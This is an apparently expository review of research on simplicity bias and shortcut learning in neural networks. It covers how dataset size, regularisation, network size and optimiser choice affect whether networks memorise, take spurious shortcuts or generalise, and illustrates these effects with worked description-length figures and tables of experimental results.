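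This is the main objection to Ge and colleagues' assumption that the true model is the simplest one that fits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds the same gap in a common explanation of why networks generalise, because even if training favours simple functions, that preference still has to be justified. The objection applies even without an explicit penalty, since ordinary training already tends to settle on simple functions that fit the data (a simplicity bias).

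### The first demonstrations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a range of known failures under the name "shortcut learning". One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

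Geirhos and colleagues also built a small example in which the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used the location shortcut. The network's design therefore affects which shortcuts are easy to learn, as does the data.

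Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. The fewer straight pieces the boundary needs, the simpler the feature. In one dataset, each input has 50 features, any one of which is enough to determine its class. One feature needs only a single threshold to separate the two classes, while each of the other 49 needs four because the classes alternate in five bands.

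After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to see which ones the networks used. The networks were reduced to guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the others at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Four standard image networks trained on pictures with a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck also used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit. L2 regularisation and dropout did not change the pattern.

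Their most surprising result came when they made the simple feature unreliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while each complex feature still gave 100%. The networks continued to ignore the complex features and reached about 95% on test data. On the training data they reached between 98% and almost 100%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions without using the features that explained them, presumably by memorising those examples. A constraint that prevented memorisation would at least leave the network with errors to correct. But the researchers had already searched over weight decay, along with learning rate, batch size and momentum, and no setting led the networks to use the complex features.

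*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model that helps explain why training picks a less reliable feature. The label y is +1 or −1. The input consists of two numbers: β_c·y, which always has the right sign, and β_s·a, where a agrees with y only with probability α. The shortcut dominates when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Each side is the average product of one input and the label. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to these averages. With α = 0.95, the average is 1 for the reliable feature and 1.8 for a shortcut twice as strong, so the shortcut's weight grows faster even though the shortcut is wrong on 5% of examples.

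These demonstrations use artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, so they had to build datasets in which the features were easy to identify. They define features rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, in balanced data where one group is harder for the network to learn than another.

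### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the solution a network learns depends on how much data there is, whereas the experiments of Shah and colleagues make simplicity bias look fixed. They treat the network as a learner that minimises description length, and calculate the expected total description length for each model it might adopt.

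Let L(p) be the length of a model p in bits. Even a perfect model needs H bits on average to encode an answer, because some answers are unpredictable, and a less accurate one needs D(p) extra bits per example. For N examples, the expected total is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

Since H is the same for every model, the learner picks the one with the smallest L(p) + N × D(p). The first term stays the same however much data there is, and the second grows with the data.

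Marty and colleagues compare three kinds of model. A shortcut model is short but often wrong. A robust model uses only features that predict the answer in every data source, so it is longer and more accurate. An environment-specific model is longer still, because it identifies which source an input came from and uses whatever predicts the answer there, as the pneumonia network did with hospitals. It is the most accurate of the three on the training sources, but it can fail at a new hospital.

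Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and adds 0.10 bits per example, the robust rule takes 120 bits and adds 0.02, and the environment-specific model takes 620 bits and adds nothing.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **70** | 130 | 620 |
| 5,000 | 520 | **220** | 620 |
| 100,000 | 10,020 | 2,120 | **620** |

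The robust rule takes 100 bits more than the shortcut and saves 0.08 bits per example, so it becomes the shorter option after 100/0.08 = 1,250 examples. The environment-specific model takes another 500 bits and saves a further 0.02 bits per example, so it becomes the shortest after 500/0.02 = 25,000. Between those two sizes, the learner generalises to new sources. Above 25,000 examples, more data of the same kind makes the learner less robust.

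There may also be no amount of data for which the robust rule needs the fewest total bits. If the rule itself took 520 bits instead of 120, it would overtake the shortcut only at 6,250 examples, but the environment-specific model would already have overtaken the robust rule at 5,000.

Strengthening the complexity penalty by multiplying L(p) by 10 has the same effect on the choice as dividing N by 10, so the robust range moves to between 12,500 and 250,000 examples. A developer with 100,000 examples would gain from the stronger penalty, because the learner would switch from the environment-specific model to the robust rule. With 5,000 examples, the same penalty would make it switch from the robust rule to the shortcut. More varied training data instead increases the number of extra bits the shortcut needs per example, as Dittrich and Kinne argued. If that number rose from 0.10 to 0.22, the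 robust rule would overtake the shortcut after only 500 examples.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. The robust feature was the digit's shape. Each digit was also red or green, and the colours had opposite meanings in two environments. In some versions, the right-hand column of pixels held a watermark, a random pattern drawn from a set specific to that environment. A network that memorised the patterns could tell the environments apart and read the answer from the colour.

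To test the shortcut against the robust rule, they removed the watermarks and drew 75% of the pictures from one environment. Colour alone then gave 75% accuracy, while shape could give 100%. To test the robust rule against the environment-specific model, they mixed the environments equally, which made colour alone useless, and flipped 15% of the labels. Shape could then reach only 85%, while colour combined with the watermark could reach 100%, but only by memorising 100 patterns, 50 for each environment.

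To predict where the network would switch, the researchers needed a description length for each feature. For each one, they shuffled everything else in the data and trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples. At each sample size, they measured how much worse the network did on the next batch of examples than the fully trained one, and added up the differences. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

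They then trained ordinary networks on the full data at many sample sizes and checked which feature each one relied on. The networks switched from colour to shape, and from shape to watermark, close to the predicted sizes. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switching points also moved as the theory predicts. A less reliable colour led to an earlier switch to shape, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermark. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely for the next.

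This is good evidence that networks are sometimes robust only within a limited range of dataset sizes. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length in any deeper sense, because the researchers measured description length by training the same kind of network. The match shows that we can predict which of several available features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

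The robust range is also hard to use in practice, because estimating the length of the robust rule required data in which only that rule predicted the answer. A developer who had such data could train on it directly. Without it, the developer cannot tell whether a dataset falls below, within or above the range, and so does not know whether a stronger complexity penalty would help.

### Training against simplicity

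If shortcuts tend to be simple, it may help to train networks away from the simplest solution. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained many networks at once and penalised them for resembling one another. They argue that networks learn the simplest solution by default, so a group forced to differ must include some that learn more complex solutions.

Their penalty compares input gradients, which record how much a small change in each part of the input would change the network's output. Two networks that rely on the same part of a picture have gradients that point in similar directions. For networks g₁ to gₙ, the objective is

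the sum of their ordinary losses + λ × the sum, over all pairs of networks and all training examples, of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The dot product ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, so training lowers the total by making the networks rely on different features.

The researchers tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of the four pictures was enough to tell the two classes apart. In each test, only one picture was informative. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each set of 32. The last row shows the accuracy of a network trained on collages in which only the tested picture was informative.

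| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Penalty on similarity | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| One informative picture | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary training runs produced networks that used the digit. For each of the other pictures, training with the similarity penalty produced some networks that used it, but none did as well as a network trained on that picture alone.

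The method doesn't identify the right network, and held-out data from the same source can't identify it either. Teney and colleagues state that OOD generalisation needs extra information, such as a few examples from the new source or an expert who inspects what each network relies on. With their method, that information isn't needed until after training. The figures in the table assume that the best network was chosen for each test.

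The gains were smaller on real photographs. Biased Action Recognition is a dataset of pictures of six activities. The training pictures show people climbing rock, for instance, while the test pictures show people climbing ice. The best of 64 networks scored 67.1% with the similarity penalty and 64.9% without it. But a penalty on the size of the gradients, which makes a function smoother, also raised the best score to 67.0%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that complexity itself helped.

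*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for finding different solutions one after another. The method trains a network, identifies the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking changes along those directions. This uncovered further features in a test with extreme simplicity bias. According to the paper, no known earlier method solves the problem generally.

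Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, make a more direct use of the idea that shortcuts are simple. If people and engineers have found a problem hard for decades, they argue, a trivial solution to it is probably false. They therefore train a very small network first and treat whatever it can master with suspicion. If this network gives the correct answer to example i a probability pᵢ, the example receives the weight

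wᵢ = 1 − pᵢ

in the training of a larger network. An example that the small network gets right with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01 and hardly affects the larger one.

They tried this on all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They added a shortcut, either a short coloured line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise, to 30% of the training pictures, with a different version for each class. Ordinary training did badly on the hardest test, which put each class's shortcut on pictures of the other class. The larger network, using the weights from the small one, did about equally well whether the shortcut was helpful, misleading or absent, though it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the shortcut was helpful.

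The first network had to be small. The researchers tested how well its weights separated pictures with a shortcut from pictures without one, and the accuracy was about 91%. With weights from a network as large as the main one, accuracy fell to 70%, which is no better than always answering "no shortcut", since 70% of the pictures had none. The large network had also learned to classify the pictures without a shortcut, so its weights didn't set them apart. A milder form of this problem appeared when a pair of classes was easy to tell apart. The small network had probably learned some of the real differences between them, and the benefit shrank.

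This result bears on the proposal to constrain training because, in these experiments, limiting a network's capacity made it specialise in the shortcut, while the larger network generalised. But the method works only if the small network can learn the shortcut and little else, and Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees this. It also needs training pictures without the shortcut. If every picture had contained the shortcut, the small network could have mastered them all, and the weights would not have distinguished any picture from the rest.

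### OccamNets

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) took the opposite approach and built a preference for simple solutions into the network, which then relied less on shortcuts. An ordinary image network passes every picture through all its layers and averages over all parts of the picture. An OccamNet has several exits along the way, each with a gate that determines whether the picture needs further processing. Training also penalises the network for using many regions of the picture. Where a region gives the correct class a below-average score, the penalty pushes that region's scores for all classes towards being equal.

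| Test | Ordinary network | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with six misleading cues | 36.8% | 65.0% |
| Objects on misleading backgrounds | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Biased Action Recognition | 51.3% | 52.6% |

In the digit data, the six cues included the digit's size and colour, the background, and letters elsewhere in the picture. Each cue matched the digit 95% of the time in training but only at chance in the test. The OccamNet did much better than the ordinary network on this test, with 8 million weights compared with 12 million (both counts assume 1,000 classes). Removing either part of the design lowered accuracy on the digits, to 35.9% with a single exit and to 48.2% without the penalty on regions.

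The conflict with the work on shortcuts is smaller than it seems, because the two measure simplicity differently. Shrestha and colleagues count a network as simple if it uses only the digit's shape, and as complex if it combines colour, texture and background. In their data, using few regions mostly means ignoring everything around the object. The penalty therefore supplies correct information about where the answer lies, much as Glowacki's penalty supplied a true symmetry of physics.

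Their breakdown by cue supports this reading. The ordinary network was 11 percentage points more accurate when the digit appeared with its usual letter than when it didn't. This difference vanished for the OccamNet. But colour belongs to the digit itself, so looking at fewer regions doesn't remove it. The OccamNet scored 96.3% when the digit had its usual colour and 61.5% when it didn't, a gap of 35 points that is smaller than the ordinary network's 46 but still large.

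The design also includes a version of Dagaev and colleagues' method. The first exit, used only in training, concentrates on examples that are already easy for it, and the next exit gives more weight to those the first gets wrong. This weighting contributed little, however. Weighting all examples equally instead lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on the objects and raised it by 1.3 points on the digits.

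However, the researchers obtained the two larger gains with settings they chose using validation pictures without the misleading correlations. On Biased Action Recognition, the gain of 1.3 points is smaller than the spread between runs. Teney and colleagues gained about 2 points on the same dataset by pushing away from the default solution, so results on this dataset offer little support for pushing in either direction.

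### Which tasks benefit from simplicity

Changing the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights, also changes the simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimiser that developers have used for large language models. In simple networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Muon adjusts each update so that all directions change at the same rate, and therefore learns strong and weak features together.

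One of their tasks tests whether a network can handle new combinations. The network receives one of four numbers from one of seven sources, each with its own code, and has to send the matching answer to one of seven destinations. Training covers 14 of the 49 routes from source to destination. Gradient descent's simplicity bias led it to a shared representation of the four numbers, which is the abstraction that advocates of constraints hope for, and the network gave the right answers on routes it had never seen. A simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 training routes perfectly by memorising each one and did poorly on the rest.

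When the data contained a shortcut, whether gradient descent or Muon did better depended on the shortcut's strength. The researchers added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, with its position revealing the answer, then tested the networks on images without it. Gradient descent was more accurate when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the stronger feature and the network learned it first. When the pixel was bright, networks trained with gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon did better.

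Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the best degree of simplicity on more than 20 datasets. They varied the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's total input into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and favours simple functions. The researchers let an outer training loop choose the curve that gave the best results on validation data, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it. To measure complexity, they moved in small steps along a straight line between two training inputs and added up the changes in the network's output:

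|f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

They averaged this sum over many such lines. A function that keeps going up and down has a higher sum than one that rises steadily.

For image classification, the learned curves barely improved on ReLU, and some closely resembled a smooth version of it already in wide use. With the same pictures, more complex functions did better when the network had to output the digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Learned curves also did better on arithmetic tasks. The best level of complexity varied across 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity price records.

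Most of these tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data. The exception used collages that each combined a digit with a photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph indicated the answer. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but the researchers had chosen that function using validation collages in which only the photograph indicated the answer. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

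Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested shifts more directly and with larger networks. They used CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures and text. Their measure of simplicity is the network's sensitivity to broad, gradual changes in a picture divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. They strengthened the bias by making the activation function smoother, then trained each version further on CIFAR-10. The results for one network, from the original activation function on the left to the smoothest on the right, were:

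| | Original | Slightly smoother | Smoother | Smoothest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10.2, another shifted test set | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Pictures with noise, blur, fog and similar damage | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
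| Pictures altered to fool the network | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger simplicity bias helped slightly more on the two shifted test sets than on ordinary test pictures. On damaged pictures, a moderate increase in the bias helped but a larger one hurt. Accuracy fell by more than a third in the last row, where the pictures contain tiny changes that an attacker computes from the network's own gradients. Chang and colleagues connect this drop to earlier findings that classifying such pictures correctly takes a more complex boundary between the classes.

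The researchers also trained CLIP on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, and tested it on a shifted set. The F1 score, which reflects both missed animals and false identifications, rose from 27.5 to 30.9 for one network with a slightly smoother activation function. For a second network it fell from 27.4 to 27.0, although the score on ordinary test pictures rose by almost 4 points. In a third network, a Transformer, they adjusted the bias towards simplicity in another way, and the score on the shifted pictures rose by about 2 points whether they strengthened or weakened it. That pattern is hard to explain by simplicity alone.

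## The size of the network

A complexity penalty discourages some ways of using a network's weights but removes none of them, whereas making the network smaller leaves it with fewer weights. Dagaev and colleagues' very small network specialised in the shortcut, but advocates of small networks are thinking of a different case, in which a network could either learn a rule or memorise a list of answers. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article from a company that studies the inner workings of networks, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that AI agents might do better with less knowledge. Assessing such ideas requires a measure of how much a network of a given size can store.

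### Counting bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to write down, so a sequence takes 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone who has the network would need to write down the same sequences. A token to which the network gives probability q then takes −log₂ q bits. If the network gives every token of a sequence a probability of 1/2, the sequence takes only 64 bits, and the other 640 must be in the network. No rule could have supplied those 640 bits, so they count as memorised.

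The researchers added up these savings for larger and larger datasets. Networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total rose and then levelled off at a maximum, which is the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters (its weights and other adjustable values) had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. Across networks of different shapes and sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since the networks might have stored more with better training.

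Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with text from web pages, which also contains patterns a network can learn. To separate memorisation from learning patterns, they counted as memorised only the information that a reference model trained on much more text could not supply. The amount memorised rose until the network reached its capacity, then fell as the dataset kept growing. Loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

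One explanation they mention is that a network that can no longer store its examples separately has to share information between them, which is the central argument for constraints. But adding data to a network of fixed size also provides more evidence about the patterns in the text, which would help a network of any size. The unseen text came from the same collection as the training text, so the improvement is on new examples of the same kind.

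By this measure, even ordinary large language models are too small to store all their training data. One 2024 model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but its developers trained it on about 7 terabytes of text, almost 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much. Small language models therefore share this limit with large ones, although they can store a smaller part of their training data.

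The rise and fall of the test loss is an example of double descent. In the usual version, researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the network. Test error rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example, then falls as the network grows further. The common explanation is that a network at this threshold can fit the examples in very few ways, so any errors in them distort the whole function. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, some of them smooth. A comparison between two sizes can therefore favour either one, depending on where they lie relative to the peak in test error.

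### Sums and capital cities

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White kept the data fixed and changed the network. They used Transformers that read and write one character at a time. Their arithmetic dataset contained every sum and difference of two digits from 0 to 9 except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5, which left 196 problems for training. A separate dataset had 50 statements that each name a country's capital, which no rule can predict.

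They found the smallest network by enlarging a minimal one until it could learn basic arithmetic. Because a network's answers are random draws from its output probabilities, they tried each withheld problem 10 times. The parameter counts below are for the arithmetic networks. The networks for the cities had slightly more parameters because the statements about cities use more characters.

| Parameters | Addition | Subtraction | Withheld problems | Capital cities |
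|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest network solved all the withheld problems but learned few of the cities. Every larger network learned most of the cities but solved none of the withheld problems, which account for the entire 2% missing from their arithmetic scores. The pattern was the same when Barron and White gave all the networks equal weight decay and no dropout. The largest network still solved none of the 40 withheld problems after 1.5 million training steps, 50 times the normal number.

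Lack of capacity may not be the reason for this result. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 1,460 parameters hold about 5,300 bits. Each answer is one of 19 numbers, so a list of all 196 answers takes about 830 bits, and the smallest network should have had about six times the capacity needed to store it. The smallest network trained on the cities had 1,930 parameters, which hold about 6,900 bits. That should also have been enough, because the 50 statements have at most 24 characters each and so take at most 6,000 bits at 5 bits per character. Morris and colleagues measured the figure of 3.6 bits on networks at least 40 times as large, so it may not apply to such small ones. Still, the comparison suggests that the difficulty of training a tiny network mattered at least as much as its capacity.

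The scoring also favours a positive result. Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps and reported its best score during training, which included the withheld problems. The smallest network reached 100% several times, so its score must have fallen in between. A developer without the withheld answers would not have known when to stop training. The 5,260-parameter network also got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training but later got them wrong. Barron and White report no repeats with other random seeds, and the contrast depends on four problems.

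Barron and White also tested the smallest network on addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out those with only single-digit numbers. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. The test was very different from the training data, in which no problem had a two-digit number before the equals sign, but a network that had learned the general rule for addition would have done better. A network can fill a gap in a 10-by-10 table by using regularities that hold only inside the table, such as each entry in a row of sums being one more than the entry before it. Barron and White call the result narrow extrapolation within the training domain. They report this test only for the smallest network, so it can't be used to compare sizes.

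Networks trained on arithmetic and cities together solved none of the withheld problems. The smallest fell to 31.2% on addition, 39.4% on subtraction and 2% on the cities. The next size up is more informative. It scored 95% on addition, 97% on subtraction and 87.6% on the cities, so it could no longer fit all its training data. According to the argument from limited storage, a network in this situation should switch to the rule and free some room for facts, but this one still solved none of the 40 withheld problems. Language models always train on a mixture of rules and facts, so this experiment is closer to their situation than the arithmetic alone.

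### When spare capacity stores the facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová make the opposite case in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. They argue that extra capacity lets one network learn a rule and store facts at the same time. Their model is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers, x₁ to x_d. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule:

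y = the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

With probability ε, the label is random, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. Such a label is a "fact", which the learner can only memorise. The learner receives the inputs and labels, but not the rule's weights or any indication of which labels are facts. The researchers score it on the share of facts in the training data that it gets wrong and the share of new inputs for which its answer differs from the rule's.

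A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs can't do well on both the facts and the rule. If it finds the rule's weights, it gets half of the facts wrong, because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the rule. A more flexible learner passes the input through a layer of units with fixed random weights and trains only the weights on their outputs. As Farné and colleagues added units to this layer, the learner got better at achieving low error on both the facts and the rule at once.

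When the layer has a very large number of units, only two of its properties matter. The first, a, is the strength of the part of its output that is linear in the input, and this part can express the rule. The second, b, is the strength of the remaining, nonlinear part. The nonlinear part responds very differently to different inputs, so the learner can use it to store the label of one input with little effect on the others.

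Regularisation controls how the learner uses the nonlinear part. The learner minimises its squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on its weights. With almost no penalty, it memorises every fact. The penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is

λ = a² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b²

or zero if this is negative. When 10% of the labels are facts, the expression in brackets is about 0.94. A layer of ReLU units has a² = 0.25 and b² ≈ 0.09, so the best λ is about 0.14. A penalty of that strength improves the learner's grasp of the rule but makes it forget some of the facts.

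The trade-off disappears when b² is 0.94 times a². The best λ is then zero, and the learner stores every fact while following the rule as closely as it could with any penalty. This is possible because, in the formula, the sum λ + b² has to reach a certain value, so a stronger nonlinear part can replace the penalty while also storing facts. Increasing b² further adds room for storage but makes the learner follow the rule less well, though it still memorises every fact.

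The researchers calculate that, with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, the balanced learner's answers differ from the rule on 20.8% of new inputs. The figure is 20.1% for the best possible method, which uses knowledge of how the data were generated and doesn't have to store any facts. These results are for squared error. With the hinge loss, another common choice, no setting gives both perfect recall and the best performance on the rule, although some come close.

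Overfitting is called benign when a network fits random labels without doing badly on new inputs. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the subject, explains that ordinary overfitting distorts the learned function everywhere, while benign overfitting distorts it only near the memorised points. It adds that memorising exceptions can protect a rule. A network that stores penguins as a special case doesn't have to change what it has learned about other birds.

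Farné and colleagues also tested trained image networks on photographs from CIFAR-10. The cats and dogs had correct labels, which served as the rule, and 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures were cars with random labels, which served as the facts. The researchers trained each network without regularisation, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. At the strength that worked best on new cats and dogs, a two-layer network got some of the car labels wrong, while a four-layer network still got them all right. However, cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the networks could easily keep the facts apart from the rule. In the mathematical model, facts and rule-following examples look alike.

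The test inputs come from the training distribution in both the theory and the experiments with photographs. In the theory they are new random numbers drawn in the same way, and in the experiments they are more photographs of cats and dogs from the same collection. The work therefore shows that a network can memorise facts and still apply a rule correctly to new examples of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether the rule would work on inputs from a different distribution.

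### What a small network leaves out

Real training data contain many rules, and some of them come up rarely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a study that Goodfire published in June 2026, examined which parts of a mixed dataset a small network fails to learn. They began with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to the losses of language models with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

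loss = L₀ + A/N^0.46 + B/D^0.51

Here L₀, A and B are constants. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but A/N^0.46 remains. For a network a tenth of the size, that term is almost three times as large. If the formula still holds with unlimited data, a small network can never learn some of what a larger one learns, however long it trains.

To find out what that is, the researchers analysed a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features. They proved that the lowest overall loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility, where

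utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature reduces the loss on that task

As an invented example, suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another makes up 8%, and in each task the first three features reduce the loss by 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, even with unlimited data. With room for a fourth feature, it starts to learn the rare task.

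This is a problem for the idea that a small network drops memorised details and keeps rules. A small network drops whatever contributes least to lowering the training loss, and that can be a rare rule. A shortcut that works on most of the training examples has high utility, which is consistent with Dagaev and colleagues' finding that a very small network learned little besides the shortcut.

The gaps between examples also make rare tasks harder to learn. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps, such as 1,280, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall share of the data the same. Small networks improved on the task after each batch but lost the gain as training on the common tasks overwrote the weights involved. Larger networks kept part of the gain and built on it with the next batch.

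The researchers then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order. The other was modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Each task had 100 symbols and therefore 10,000 pairs, half for training and half for testing. Examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every 10 batches.

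Larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples. They were also more accurate on the unseen pairs, so they had learned more than a list of the training examples. On modular addition, only larger models that saw frequent examples showed grokking, a late switch from memorising examples to using a rule that also fits unseen ones. The researchers measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction the weights had to move to learn the comparison task. The overlap was noticeable and erratic in a model with 20 million parameters, and close to zero in one with 1 billion.

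Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation can help a network learn an abstraction. If a rule's examples are far apart in training, the network has to retain something from each until it has seen enough of them to learn what they share. This contradicts the argument that a network learns a rule only if it cannot store the examples. The evidence is good for new examples of the same kind, but the test pairs were a random half of all pairs, so the experiment did not deliberately make the test data different in kind from the training data. They also point out that showing a task more often may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the network.

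### Size and new combinations

Experiments on new combinations of known parts come closer to OOD generalisation, and early results gave little reason to expect larger networks to do better on them. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When the researchers trained existing language models further on this task, larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models were only given examples in the prompt, without changing their weights, larger ones did better, but still not as well as smaller models with further training.

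Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, obtained clearer gains in a setting they fully controlled. They built each task by combining a few modules from a larger set. In their main example, each module is a table of weights, and the sum of several tables gives a small network whose output the learner must reproduce. Choosing 3 of 16 modules gives 560 combinations, and varying the strength of each module gives many more tasks. The learner, a plain fully connected network, receives an input and a description of the task. The researchers withheld some combinations from training and tested the learner on them.

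Given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on the withheld combinations, even though they also had more room to memorise the training combinations. With 16 modules taken 3 at a time, the networks' outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a plain code, a sentence or a set of examples. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent the general solution with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A memorising network would have to store each combination separately, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of modules.

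Two features of this experiment limit what we can conclude from it about memorisation. The computer generated new inputs throughout training, so the networks had no short, fixed list to memorise. The training tasks also had to cover the possibilities well. The networks performed worse when a module appeared rarely or never in training, or when the modules fell into separate groups that training never combined. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion about images. In their experiments, success on new combinations depended on the variety of combinations in the training data, not on the amount of data.

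Medium-sized networks did best at analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) created two groups of 10 invented entities, with the same pattern of relations in each. One test asked a Transformer to chain two relations it had learned separately, as in working out that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The other asked for an entity's counterpart in the other group, as the Sun in the solar system corresponds to the nucleus in an atom. Chaining improved steadily with size. Networks with a width of 64 (the number of values used to represent each token) almost never found the counterparts. They succeeded most often at widths of 128 and 256, and less often at 512.

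That is weak support for a limit on size. Each run tested only one withheld pair of counterparts out of 10, and the results are averages of three runs. Deeper networks also seemed to do worse on analogies until Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates, which restored their performance. The drop at width 512 could have a similar cause. As with width, a moderate amount of weight decay worked best. It made analogies emerge sooner, whereas a large amount prevented them, although chaining still succeeded.

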